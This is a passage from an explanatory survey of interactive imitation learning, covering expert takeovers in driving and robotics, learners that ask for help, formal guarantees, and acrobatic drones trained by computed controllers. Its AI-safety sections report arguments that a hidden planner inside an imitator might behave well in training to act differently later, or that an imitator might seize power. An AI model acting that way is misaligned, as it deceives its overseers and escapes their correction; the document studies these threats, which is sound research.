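| Behavioral cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

The reported rates imply that each policy drove only about a kilometer. A policy that averages one collision per kilometer would complete about 37% of kilometers without one, so the real-car test can't distinguish HG-DAgger from DAgger. Kelly and colleagues say the data are too limited for firm conclusions. The version of DAgger they tested was also hard for people to work with, because even in its fifth round the car carried out the expert's command at only about 44% of the steps, chosen at random. They didn't compare HG-DAgger with labeling from slow video.

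The evidence for the doubt threshold is stronger. In simulation, the trained learner had 0.6 collisions per kilometer when it started in states below the threshold and 7.5 when it started in states above it. For road departures, the figures were 0.6 and 12.1.

### Dangers the driver doesn't notice

Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that HG-DAgger doesn't suit domains where the expert "cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations." The formula for Dᵢ shows why. If s is dangerous but the expert thinks it is safe, then g(s) = 0 and the formula excludes s from D₁ and every later round, however often the learner passes through it. The dataset will contain a label for s only if the expert happened to drive through it during the initial recordings that make up D₀.

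In ordinary DAgger, the expert would at least label s, though perhaps wrongly. HG-DAgger's learner may still act correctly in s if the right action resembles what it learned elsewhere, but nothing in the training checks whether it does.

Black ice on a bend looks like an ordinary wet road, so the learner approaches at normal speed and the expert sees no reason to take over. When the car starts to slide, the expert grabs the wheel, and the dataset gains labels for a sliding car. The learner can then get better at recovering from slides, but it has no label for slowing down before the bend. If the slide is unrecoverable, even the labels for the slide are of little use. The doubt measure probably won't help either, because networks trained on wet roads are likely to give similar outputs on the icy bend.

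*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of the same problem. Here the expert does recognize the danger, but only after the learner has entered it. At a fork, going right is safe, while going left leads to a bad state where the expert always takes over and demonstrates the way out. A learner that always goes left and then copies the way out perfectly makes no errors on the takeover labels, so HG-DAgger does not favor going right. In practice, the initial recordings would often show the expert going right, so the failure can occur only at a fork that those recordings missed.

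DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply to HG-DAgger, because the guarantee's ε is an average error over all the learner's states, while HG-DAgger's training error covers only the stretches after a takeover. Spencer and colleagues prove that HG-DAgger can learn to imitate the expert's recoveries almost as well as the best available policy, but that the policy it learns may be arbitrarily bad at avoiding situations that require a recovery.

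### How long a takeover takes

Even when experts recognize a danger, they produce no labels until they act. Research on automated cars gives an idea of the delay. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees. It cites a study of 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The overall average was 1.14 seconds.

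Experiments, nearly all of them in driving simulators, give longer times. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average times from 129 studies. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 seconds to almost 20. The longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so some of these figures reflect how long people chose to take. Drivers were faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment, and when they weren't holding a device or looking at something else.

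The table shows how far a car travels in that time. The 0.87 seconds comes from an experiment in which people braked for a conspicuous red stop sign.

| Speed | 0.87 s | 1.14 s | 2.72 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 4 m | 6 m | 14 m |
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 16 m | 38 m |
| 120 km/h | 29 m | 38 m | 91 m |

Kelly and colleagues started their simulated safety tests at 4 to 5 meters per second. At that speed, an alert driver has time to react between obstacles 30 meters apart. At motorway speed, the car would cover nearly all of that distance during even the fastest of these reactions.

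HG-DAgger's expert has the advantage of watching the road throughout, but gets no request to take over, which could make the takeover much slower. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links takeover alerts to 64.7% shorter takeover times. The published times also start from a request or a visible event on the road, so they leave out any time an expert spends wondering whether the learner is about to correct itself.

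People supervising robots seem to wait before taking over. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. The robot's action just before a takeover was about as good as its actions at other times, but over the preceding steps it had stopped making progress or had lost ground. The mistake that caused the trouble may therefore come well before the first label.

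One remedy is to relabel the steps before the takeover. Bi, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Navigation by Imitation in a Pedestrian-Rich Environment*, trained a small robot car to drive among pedestrians on a campus. Its computer kept a short record of recent states. When the expert took over, the computer used the difference between the expert's command and the learner's to adjust the commands recorded just before the takeover. This can make up for a slow reaction, but only if the expert eventually reacts.

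Haste can also make the labels worse. Liang and colleagues report that drivers with very little time take over faster but tend to overreact. HG-DAgger adds those first hard swerves to the dataset as correct actions.

### When silence counts as approval

HG-DAgger discards everything the learner does while the expert is not intervening. Spencer and colleagues' method, Expert Intervention Learning, uses that data. It assumes that if the expert didn't take over, the learner's driving was "good enough".

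The learner gives each possible action a penalty score and chooses the action with the lowest score. Training pushes the scores below a fixed threshold for actions that the expert let pass, and above it for the last few actions before a takeover. During the recovery, training gives the expert's action the lowest score of all available actions.

This worked well on a one-tenth-scale car. On a sharp right turn, the learner consistently avoided collisions after 311 samples of expert control, while cloning still did not after 1,680. HG-DAgger needed only 223 samples, but its policy was jerky because most of its labels came from sudden recoveries. On a measure of jerkiness, HG-DAgger scored 0.0217, the new method 0.0135 and a human driver 0.0114.

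The extra data helps as long as the expert's silence means the driving was acceptable. On the icy bend, the expert was silent because they couldn't see the ice. HG-DAgger leaves that state unlabeled, but Expert Intervention Learning labels normal speed on ice as good enough, and training then lowers the cost score of driving that way. Each uneventful pass adds another such label, so with this method an unnoticed danger raises η, the label error rate.

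The method does better than HG-DAgger in one case, when the harm leads to a takeover soon after its cause. In the tests, it marked the last 15 steps before a takeover, about 3 meters of driving, as bad. If the car starts to slide within that distance of reaching the ice, the method marks the approach to the slide as bad even though the expert never saw the ice. If the harm appears later, or never leads to a takeover, the method still treats the approach as approved.

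Spencer and colleagues also tried an inconsistent expert in a simulated racing game, using a neural network that often gave very different scores to states that looked alike, so some bad states passed as good. Both their method and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. Because HG-DAgger did too, the test doesn't show how much of the harm came from mistaken approval.

Some methods go further and train the learner to avoid takeovers. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) finds that one of these, RLIF, performs well when takeovers are highly informative but worse as they become less informative. More than one policy can usually avoid takeovers, and if the expert rarely takes over, a great many will, including poor ones. *MILE* (2025) instead tries to model why the expert stays out. That could help with an expert who is merely patient, but records of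 one person's takeovers contain little information about a danger that person never reacts to.

A drop in takeovers could therefore mean either that the learner has improved or that the expert has become less attentive.

### Letting the learner ask

The learner can also decide when to call the expert. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the learner calls the expert in novel states, where the networks in an ensemble disagree (much as in the doubt measure), and in risky states, where it is unlikely to finish the task. A separate network estimates the probability of success from past runs, giving less weight to success that takes longer, and the risk is 1 minus that estimate.

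The engineers choose how often the learner may ask for help, for example at 1% of steps, and past data then determines the thresholds. At 1%, a state counts as novel or risky if it scores higher on that measure than 99% of earlier states. The expert keeps control until the learner's proposed action is close to the expert's own and the risk has fallen below its median.

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. The trained policies then worked without help:

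| Method | Successes out of 100 | Expert actions per successful training run |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 24 | not applicable |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 43.6 |
| ThriftyDAgger without the novelty test | 49 | 35.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger without the risk test | 49 | 7.8 |

Hoque and colleagues conclude that the learner's requests were at least as informative as takeovers a person chose. But ThriftyDAgger collected more than twice as many expert actions per successful run as HG-DAgger, which may explain part of its lead.

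The benefit for the expert's attention is clearer. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots at once. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch all three continuously, and the robots completed 5.1 tasks on average. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 with slightly fewer expert actions, and the participants played a card-matching game between requests.

When the learner can request help, nobody has to spot every problem by watching. A state that looks normal to a person may be unusual in the sensor data, or may resemble earlier states that ended in failure. The icy bend could still pass both tests if its sensor data resembles that of a wet road and no earlier run ended in a slide there. The risk estimate also depends on a reliable test of success, which Hoque and colleagues assume is available. They trust the estimate only near the data it was trained on, and rely on the novelty test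 elsewhere.

After a request for help, the expert still has to know what to do and have time to do it. The simulated robots waited for their turn, but a car on a motorway can't wait. Formal guarantees for agents that ask for help, which the next section covers, also depend on assumptions about the person who answers.

### Robots trained on takeovers in 2025 and 2026

Some of the most capable robot systems are now trained partly on takeovers. In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence used them to train π*0.6, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The model also learns from its own attempts. For each action, the training method estimates the advantage, meaning how much better or worse the action turned out than expected, and gives the model this estimate as an extra input. When the robot is in use, this input is set to the value that indicates good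 actions.

*Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) combined this technique with several others for the LeHome Challenge 2026, a competition in which two robot arms fold clothes. The system won the simulation round against 61 other teams, with a success rate of 79.63%, but human corrections contributed little to that win. Larchenko built a tool for loading saved failures and repairing them by remote control, but the simulated arms were hard to steer. By the time the tool worked, the policy folded better than its human teacher could.

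Corrections mattered more in the final, on real robots, where the system came second with 865 points to the winner's 895. Larchenko let the policy fold, took over as soon as it began to fail, then handed control back. A foot pedal switched between modes, and the control arms followed the robot's movements throughout so a takeover didn't cause a jump. The final training data included 471 episodes collected this way, 321 that Larchenko controlled from start to finish, and 500 from the organizers.

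Larchenko could not compute advantages on the real robot, so the takeovers served as a substitute. Human corrections got the highest weight in training. The robot's own actions got a low weight, which fell to zero over the five seconds before a takeover. Not taking over therefore still counts as mild approval, but a mistaken approval affects training much less than a correction does. Larchenko calls the corrections one of the most useful tools in the project, although there was no test of the system without them.

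Folding suits this method because the person doesn't need to react quickly or know much. Cloth on a table mostly stays where it is when the arms stop, so a late takeover rarely does lasting harm. Most people can see when a sleeve is in the wrong place and know where it should go. A bad fold can usually be undone, which keeps the recovery cost u low.

Even here, it may be a mistake to treat every correction as the right action. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, corrections were worse than the demonstrations people gave from the start of a task, and the fully trained policy's preferred action often differed from the correction and had equal or higher value. Their method gives the learner a bonus for actions taken during a takeover, which encourages it to explore them. A separate estimate, based only on task success, keeps the bonus from rewarding the steps that led to the takeover. The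 bonus fades as takeovers become rarer, and the learner can end up doing the task differently from the person who corrected it.

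## An agent that asks a human when it is unsure

ThriftyDAgger's simulated robots asked for help with a task that people knew how to do. Some AI safety researchers have suggested a similar arrangement for far more capable systems. Developers may not know how to write down what an advanced AI should value, and they may need to correct any values they give it later. In the meantime, the AI could do what people would do in its place, and let a human decide when it isn't sure what they would do.

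Michael Cohen proposed a plan of this kind in *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion. Researchers would put a group of people in a house with a computer, record how they respond to what appears on the screen, and train a system to respond the same way. Large numbers of fast copies might then be able to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. In the comments, Cohen described a version that keeps the people on call. Before each action, the system estimates how much it would learn from seeing their choice, and lets them choose if that estimate exceeds a threshold.

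### The lowest-probability rule

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) developed a related algorithm and proved guarantees for it. The learner starts with a collection of models of the expert. Each model gives a probability for every action, based on everything that has happened so far. Each model's weight is the learner's current probability that the model is the true one. When the expert acts, the learner multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. The learner's own actions don't change the weights, because they aren't evidence about the expert.

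At each step, the learner does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number the engineers choose.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. With whatever probability is left over, it asks the expert, who chooses the action.

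Suppose the learner is at a fork and has three models of the expert.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Model C | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Learner acting alone | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The learner goes left with probability 0.3, goes right with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.6. As long as one of the three models is true, the learner never takes either direction on its own more often than the expert would. If any one plausible model gave going right a probability of zero, the learner would go right only when it asked and the expert chose that direction. The rule resembles the ensemble doubt in the driving tests, but here disagreement among the models directly sets how often the learner asks.

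If the models start with equal weights and the expert answers "left", the weights become 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. If the learner keeps returning to the same fork and the expert's first three answers are all "left", model C's weight falls to about 0.02. With α at 0.05, the learner then drops model C. From then on, it goes left with probability 0.8, goes right with probability 0.1, and asks the expert with probability 0.1.

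But model C might have been the true one. An expert who goes left 30% of the time will go left three times in a row about once in 37 tries. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of ever dropping the true model is at most α/w, where w is that model's starting weight, so the bound here is 15%. Lowering α to 0.001 cuts the bound to 0.3%, but the learner then keeps doubtful models for longer and asks more questions.

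### What the guarantee covers

The agent's results are compared with what would have happened if the expert had been in control the whole time. The world never has to reset, and both it and the expert may change over time. DAgger's theory, by contrast, assumes that the learner can restart the task after a failure.

For the result to hold, the true description of the expert must be among the learner's models, α must be well below that model's starting weight, and the environment must be "fair", meaning that an action has the same effects whether the learner or the expert chose it.

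A short calculation shows how the protection works. Let p be the probability that the expert would take some action, and θ the probability that the learner asks. The learner takes the action alone with probability at most p, and the expert takes it after a question with probability θp, so the total probability of the action is at most (1 + θ)p. If model B is true, the expert would go right 20% of the time. The learner and expert together go right 22% of the time, with 10% from the learner acting alone and 12% from the expert's answers.

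An action that the expert would never take therefore stays impossible, and any other action becomes at most twice as likely in a single step. Over a long run these small increases multiply, so it matters how fast θ falls. Cohen and colleagues prove that the sum of θ³ over the learner's whole life is, on average, at most

Aα⁻³(24/w + 12),

where A is the number of possible actions. The sum could not stay finite if the learner kept asking at a steady rate, so questions become rarer. They also prove that if an event is unlikely enough with the expert in control, it is unlikely with the learner in control too, provided the learner keeps the true model.

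An event must be extremely improbable to count as "unlikely enough". In the fork example, with α at 0.05 and a run of 100 steps, the bound falls below 1 only for events that the expert would cause with a probability of less than about 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. In practice, the theorem mainly protects against things the expert would never do, rather than things they would do rarely.

The algorithm did much better than its bounds in a small simulation. The learner imitated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and it had about 530,000 models of how the agent might choose. Each run had 32,768 steps, of which about 12,300 called for a recommendation. The learner asked about 487 times per run, and no client quit in 20 runs. However, the true model was always among the learner's models. Cohen and colleagues accept that a computer model of a real person will always differ somewhat from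 the person, and that in many settings the true model can't be included. If all the models share the same error, their predictions may match, and the learner will act on the error without asking.

### What other methods assume about the adviser

A learner that copies an expert will generally do no better than the expert. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) aims instead for the best possible policy. The learner knows which states bring rewards but not where its actions lead. Some actions lead into traps, states that cause a loss of reward it can never recover. In one possible world, action a earns a reward at every step, while action b leads somewhere with no rewards and no way out. In another, the two actions are swapped. Without help, no algorithm can do well in both worlds.

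Kosoy's learner has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the adviser. It picks one at random, according to their current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a stretch of time. It takes an action only if every hypothesis still under consideration gives the adviser some chance of taking that action. Otherwise, it lets the adviser act. This check works because Kosoy assumes that the adviser never enters a trap, so anything the adviser might do is safe.

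In every state, the adviser must also take an action that is best in the long run with a probability above some number ε, which can be small. If ε is 1%, an adviser who finds the best action 2% of the time is good enough, and in a world without traps even one who acts at random can qualify. The advice can be mediocre, but it must never be disastrous. If the learner plans 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on its average loss falls by a factor of ten, and the number of calls to the adviser grows about tenfold.

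In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider a learner whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe. The chances of getting through each step safely multiply, so a 99.99% chance per step leaves a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps. The learner never sees these chances and has to rely on a mentor, who follows a fixed policy that need not be the best one.

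Their algorithm mostly follows its own prediction of what the mentor would do. It asks when the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which it asked and the mentor chose the predicted action. This depends on an assumption they call local generalization. Let x be the current situation and x′ an earlier one. Then

|safety of the mentor's action for x − safety, in x, of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ L × distance(x, x′),

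where L is a constant. In other words, advice about one situation must be nearly as good in a similar one.

Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the share of steps at which it asks questions falls toward zero, even with a perfectly safe mentor. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the learner find it in another. The learner never asks about most sections, so it has to guess in them. However, if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn, the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's as the run gets longer, while it asks at a shrinking share of steps.

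In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this to a learner that also has to earn rewards. They compare the learner's results in the states it reaches with the mentor's results in the states the mentor would reach. Otherwise, a learner that has fallen into a trap could score well by behaving there as the mentor would.

The learner may need to ask very many questions. If n numbers describe each state, the bound on questions over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). With n = 10 and a million steps, that is about 530,000 questions, ignoring constant factors. At that rate, halving the share of steps on which the learner asks a question would take about four million times as many steps. The method also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, which Plaut and colleagues describe as a major open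 problem.

The four papers ask different things of the person who answers:

| | What the adviser must do when asked | What the learner's results are compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Act as one of the learner's models predicts | The same person in control throughout |
| Kosoy | Never enter a trap, and take a best long-term action with probability above ε | The best possible policy |
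| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Follow a fixed policy from a known class, with advice that carries over to similar situations | The mentor's choices in the same situations |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | The same as in 2024 | The mentor's results in the mentor's own states |

Only Kosoy requires the answers to be good. Under the other guarantees, a learner may be about as reckless as its adviser. Plaut, Zhu and Russell recognize this and argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe. They suggest that if there is no such mentor, it may be better not to build the application.

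### The human safety objection

These methods tend to send people the cases that are unfamiliar to the learner or hard for it to predict. Some of those cases may be unfamiliar to people too. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, raised this problem in two December 2018 posts, which appear in LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* collection. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different. Evolution and experience have prepared people for a limited range of situations, and their judgments may be wrong or make little sense outside that range. Dai calls these "human safety problems".

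One of Dai's examples is a computer game in which creatures that seem sentient have evolved by accident. Is it wrong to switch the game off? Does it help to save a copy first if nobody plans to run it again? Few people would trust their instincts here, and always leaving the game on isn't safe either, because it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere. Checking instincts against careful reasoning often works, but both can be wrong in the same direction, for example when someone reasons toward a conclusion they already want.

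Having power over others is another unfamiliar situation. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, the commenter shminux argues that people are fairly harmless when they have little power over others, but that individuals and groups often change when they gain it. A large group of imitations might become a clique hostile to actual humans. Cohen was confident that 7 billion copies, one to monitor each person, would be enough for his plan, and nobody has experience of being one of billions of copies or of being in charge of them.

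Cohen replied that the useful question is what the real people would do if the system called them in. He didn't expect "well-adjusted humans" to cause a catastrophe, however strange things became. He also thought the people in charge could control the copies, because they would decide what information and rewards the copies received. Another participant answered that running such a system could corrupt the values of the people in charge.

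The discussion also raised the problem that a person called in occasionally hasn't seen most of what the fast imitation has done. Cohen suggested that the person could review the last hundred or so actions and rely on well-documented work. That may be enough for a simple task, but if the imitation has been writing a large program for months, a sensible person could easily give a bad answer because they don't know enough about the work so far.

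### The case that imitation is safe anyway

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of humans would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person. Since training rewards the system for being hard to tell apart from people, Cohen and Hutter think anyone who predicts such an outcome needs a very careful argument.

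Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments against this view, most of which involve some part of the imitator pursuing its own ends. One, which they attribute to David Krueger, is that "achieve X by the best possible means" may be a simpler explanation of some human actions than "achieve X as a human would", and that the best possible means could include seizing power. They reply that the learner has to explain all its data, that people's behavior is full of shortcuts and half-measures, and that no human has ever pursued a goal in the all-out way this argument requires.

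Another argument is that a hidden planner inside the system might imitate well during training so that it survives to act differently later. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a planner would do nothing useful during training except approve the output of the part that does the imitating, so training would tend to replace it with something simpler. They acknowledge that this answer is not conclusive.

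The main argument is a strong reply to the fear that an accurate imitator would set out to destroy humanity, but a weaker reply to Dai. People have never had total control, but they have also never been able to run at high speed in millions of copies, so history shows little about what they would do with that ability. The argument also concerns only extinction. A well-meaning person could still make a lesser but irreversible mistake because they didn't understand the situation, and a faithful imitator would do the same.

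### Staying in familiar states when the world changes

A second reply is that a cautious learner would rarely need advice about very strange situations because it would avoid them. The proofs partly support this. Unlike DAgger's early policies, Cohen and colleagues' learner asks for help when its models disagree, so its run should look much like one with the expert in control. Plaut and colleagues' 2025 proof divides the learner's shortfall into the loss from choosing worse actions than the mentor and the loss from reaching worse states, and shows that both become small relative to the length of the run. A mentor's inability to help in some remote state does little harm if neither the mentor nor the learner is likely to reach it.

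But the learner doesn't control everything that happens. Suppose it runs a power grid by imitating the grid's operators, and a solar storm stronger than any on record hits. The storm would have come even if the operators had been in control. What happens to each guarantee?

Cohen and colleagues' guarantee still holds, because their proof allows the world to change. The learner still behaves much as the operators would, but the operators have never dealt with such a storm. Plaut and colleagues' 2024 guarantee can also hold, since they allow an adversary to choose the situations. It compares the learner with a mentor facing the same storm, so it provides little assurance if that mentor is likely to fail. Kosoy's guarantee depends on the assumption that the operators would avoid every trap, so it applies only if they would do so during the storm.

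Avoiding unfamiliar states protects only against trouble that the learner would otherwise cause. An outside event, such as a storm that the operators misread, still raises η, the label error rate, in any method that relies on their answers.

Deploying such a system can also change its environment. If one operator's imitation runs thousands of grids at once, or attackers treat it differently from a human operator, the same action may have different effects depending on whether the human or the imitation chose it. The environment is then no longer fair in Cohen and colleagues' sense, so their bounds on bad events don't apply. Cohen's original plan, with its billions of copies, would put imitations of people in a situation that no person has been in.

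### Predicting a person and doubting a person

The lowest-probability rule measures only uncertainty about what the expert would do. Three cases from the storm show how this differs from doubt about whether the expert would be right.

In the first case, every model gives a 95% chance that the operators would reconnect a line and a 5% chance that they would leave it off. Reconnecting is normally correct, but in this storm it would destroy a transformer. The lowest probabilities that any model gives to the two actions are 0.95 and 0.05, which add up to 1, so the learner never asks and almost always reconnects the line.

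In the second case, the operators are baffled, and every model correctly predicts that they would pick one of two options at random. The lowest probability any model gives each option is therefore 0.5. The learner again never asks, and it also picks at random.

In the third, one model gives a 90% chance of reconnecting the line and another gives 10%. The learner asks with probability 0.8. The operators may know exactly what to do, but the learner hasn't seen enough of their decisions to predict this one.

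A smaller α doesn't solve the first two cases. It keeps more models under consideration, which makes the learner less likely to mispredict what the operators would do, but those models still don't estimate whether the operators' choice would work. Plaut and colleagues' distance test could prompt a question in those two cases if the storm looked unlike anything the learner had asked about before. But the learner would then accept the answer whether or not the mentor had seen anything similar.

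An AI that imitates people can pick up some of their caution. If operators who don't understand a situation would disconnect part of the grid and wait for advice, an AI that imitates them faithfully would do the same. This doesn't help when people are wrong and don't realize it.

To allow for those, the learner needs a target other than what the person would actually do. Dai suggests aiming at what idealized people would conclude in a safe and familiar setting with time to think, and treating real people's answers as evidence about that. The learner could then consider that an operator may be mistaken, because the real and idealized answers can differ. Paul Christiano's proposals, which a later section covers, instead give the person help from AI systems. One objection to Dai's approach is that people in a situation may judge it better than people who imagine it from a safe distance. Nobody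 can record what the idealized operators would do in the storm, either, so the learner would have to infer it from what real operators did in calmer conditions.

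## Acrobatic drones taught by a computed controller

Engineers know a drone's physics and can specify the loop they want it to fly, so they can compute a good command at every moment, which they can't do for a power grid in an unprecedented storm. In *Deep Drone Acrobatics*, Kaufmann, Loquercio and colleagues (2020) used a computed controller as the expert to train a drone to fly stunts that challenge even the best human pilots.

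A person would struggle to label these flights. The drone circles at about 4.5 meters per second with a radius of 1.5 meters, so a loop takes about two seconds, and the racing pilots' average delay of 220 milliseconds is about a tenth of that. Each label also has four numbers (the total thrust and the speed of rotation about three axes), and the learner issues about 100 commands a second. The forest pilot had to give only one number about ten times a second and still needed slow replay.

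### How the controller labels a state

A person first designs the maneuver. Its core is a circle flown at constant speed, fast enough that the drone doesn't go into free fall at the top. For the circle's radius, the minimum speed is about 3.8 meters per second, and Kaufmann and colleagues add a margin of 10%. Smooth curves lead into and out of the circle. The resulting reference trajectory lists the position, orientation, velocity and rotation the drone should have every fiftieth of a second.

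The expert is a model predictive controller. It plans a short way ahead, gives the first command of its plan, and then plans again from wherever the drone has ended up. Each time, it looks for the commands that minimize

Σₖ (dₖᵀQdₖ + cₖᵀRcₖ),

where dₖ is the predicted difference between the drone's state and the reference k steps ahead, and cₖ is the command at that step. Q and R are matrices of weights chosen by the engineers. Q sets how much each kind of deviation matters, and R discourages large commands. A simplified set of equations of motion predicts where each command would take the drone.

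The controller can label states that no good demonstration would contain. If the learner has drifted half a meter outside the loop, the controller solves the same problem from there. But it needs the drone's exact state, which is available only in simulation, so all the training took place there.

Training followed DAgger, with five rounds of 30 flights. The simulator carried out the learner's command only if it was close enough to the controller's, and the permitted difference doubled after each round. This limit kept the learner from crashing in the early rounds. At 30% of steps the simulator used a random command instead, which led the drone into a wider range of states.

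### Flying without the exact position

The learner is a neural network that receives the reference trajectory and recent data from a camera and motion sensors. A simulated room doesn't look like a real one, so the network gets tracked points instead of raw camera images. A standard vision program picks out distinctive points, such as corners, and tracks them from one image to the next. The network receives 40 points at a time, with each point's position in the image, how far it has moved, and how long the program has tracked it. These numbers depend mostly on the shape of the scene and the drone's motion, and much less on colors or lighting. Other software corrects the motion data for sensor bias and gravity.

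Kaufmann and colleagues prove that the performance lost in moving from simulation to reality is at most proportional to the difference between simulated and real sensor readings. Removing details that differ between the two lowers this limit, but not necessarily the loss itself. Their experiment gives more direct evidence that removing such details helps. A network trained on raw images completed 80% of its flights in the training scene and none after the background changed, while a network that used tracked points completed every flight with both backgrounds.

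The next table compares the learner with a similar predictive controller that had to estimate the drone's position from the same onboard sensors. The Matty Flip is a backward loop that begins with a half turn, and the Combo joins three barrel rolls, two loops and a Matty Flip. The errors are average distances from the reference in simulation.

| | Matty Flip error | Combo error | Combo success |
|---|---|---|---|
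| Controller with estimated position | 92 cm | 164 cm | 70% |
| Learner, motion sensors only | 67 cm | 134 cm | 85% |
| Learner, motion sensors and camera | 53 cm | 128 cm | 95% |

The controller was a good expert largely because it had access to the exact state. Without it, the same kind of controller flew worse than the network the expert had trained.

The trained network then flew a real drone with no further training. It completed ten out of ten attempts at each of three maneuvers, and the safety pilot never had to step in. If its true success rate were 90%, it would still complete all thirty attempts about 4% of the time. Kaufmann and colleagues didn't test a learner trained on a human pilot's labels, so the comparison with people is based on how hard pilots find these maneuvers.

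### What the substitution needed

A computed controller could replace the pilot because the engineers had a simulator, a known objective and a solver fast enough to label every state the learner reached with an action. The simulator provided the exact state, could be paused while the solver ran, and made crashes harmless.

The simulator can pause while the solver computes, so the solver only has to be fast enough for training. The expert in *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2021) was much too slow to fly a drone. For each state, it used a complete 3D map to sample 50,000 possible paths for the next second and kept the best three. The training set contained about 90,000 such states. The learner, which received only noisy depth images and data on its own motion, then flew through real forests and over snowy mountain terrain. It never crashed there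 at 3 or 5 meters per second, and it completed eight of ten flights at 7 meters per second. The forest drone taught by a human had flown at 1.5 meters per second.

At 10 meters per second, the success rate in natural surroundings fell to 60%. Loquercio and colleagues say that even the expert, with its perfect map, often fails to find a safe path at that speed because so few exist. Engineers can therefore lack correct labels in simulation too, when the search becomes too hard.

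People still set the objective. Kaufmann's team chose the maneuvers and the weights in the cost function, and the controller only worked out how to fly the maneuvers. The cost function has no term for obstacles, so if the reference trajectory passed through a wall, the controller would label the states in front of the wall with commands to keep going. Those labels would be correct under the cost function, even though following them would crash the drone. Loquercio's team added a collision cost, which meant deciding how much weight to give avoiding collisions relative to staying on course.

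### Through a gap with five centimeters to spare

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies*, left more of the maneuver to the computer. Their drone is 38 centimeters wide and 10 high, and has to fly through a 20-by-60-centimeter opening. When the opening is tilted, the drone has to tilt with it. A perfectly centered drone has 5 centimeters of clearance above and below.

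The expert learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, with no set path to follow. The main reward was for getting through without touching the frame. Random attempts almost never do this, so many practice runs began partway along a path computed by a planning program. With these starting points, the expert's success rate in simulation reached about 96%, compared with at most 70% for the same amount of practice without them. Training took about an hour and a half on one desktop computer.

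The expert received the drone's velocity and the positions of 32 points around the opening. DAgger then trained a network to imitate the expert from only a simplified camera image and the drone's tilt. In real flights, the network flew the drone through the opening in 29 of 30 attempts when the opening was rolled to one side by up to 60 degrees, and in 27 of 30 at steeper angles, up to vertical. The drone rolled at up to 6 radians per second, or about 76 degrees in 220 milliseconds, so a pilot reacting to its movement would be far too late.

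The network could also follow an opening that someone moved by hand, although it had never trained on moving ones. Most tests used glowing frames that are easy to detect in an image, and Wu and colleagues think the main remaining problem is extending the method to ordinary surroundings.

They also compared the network with its expert on openings of different sizes. The two did about equally well on a 23-by-69-centimeter opening. At 17 by 51 centimeters, the expert did much better when the opening was tilted by 60 or 80 degrees. At 14 by 42 centimeters, both usually failed. The information available only to the expert therefore mattered most when the task was hard but still possible.

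### Correct labels that are harmful to copy

Sometimes a privileged expert's extra knowledge makes its labels actively misleading. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, illustrate this with a set of doors. Suppose there are four:

- Door 1 opens with a fixed code and gives a reward of 1.
- Doors 2, 3 and 4 need no code. One of them, chosen at random each time, gives a reward of 2. The other two give −2.

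The expert knows where the 2 is and always opens that door. The learner sees four identical doors. Over many runs, a third of the expert's labels are "door 2", a third "door 3" and a third "door 4". The learner can't tell these runs apart, so the best it can do as an imitator is to choose one of those three doors at random. Its average reward is then

⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × (−2) = −⅔.

It could have earned 1 every time by learning the code, but no label ever mentions door 1.

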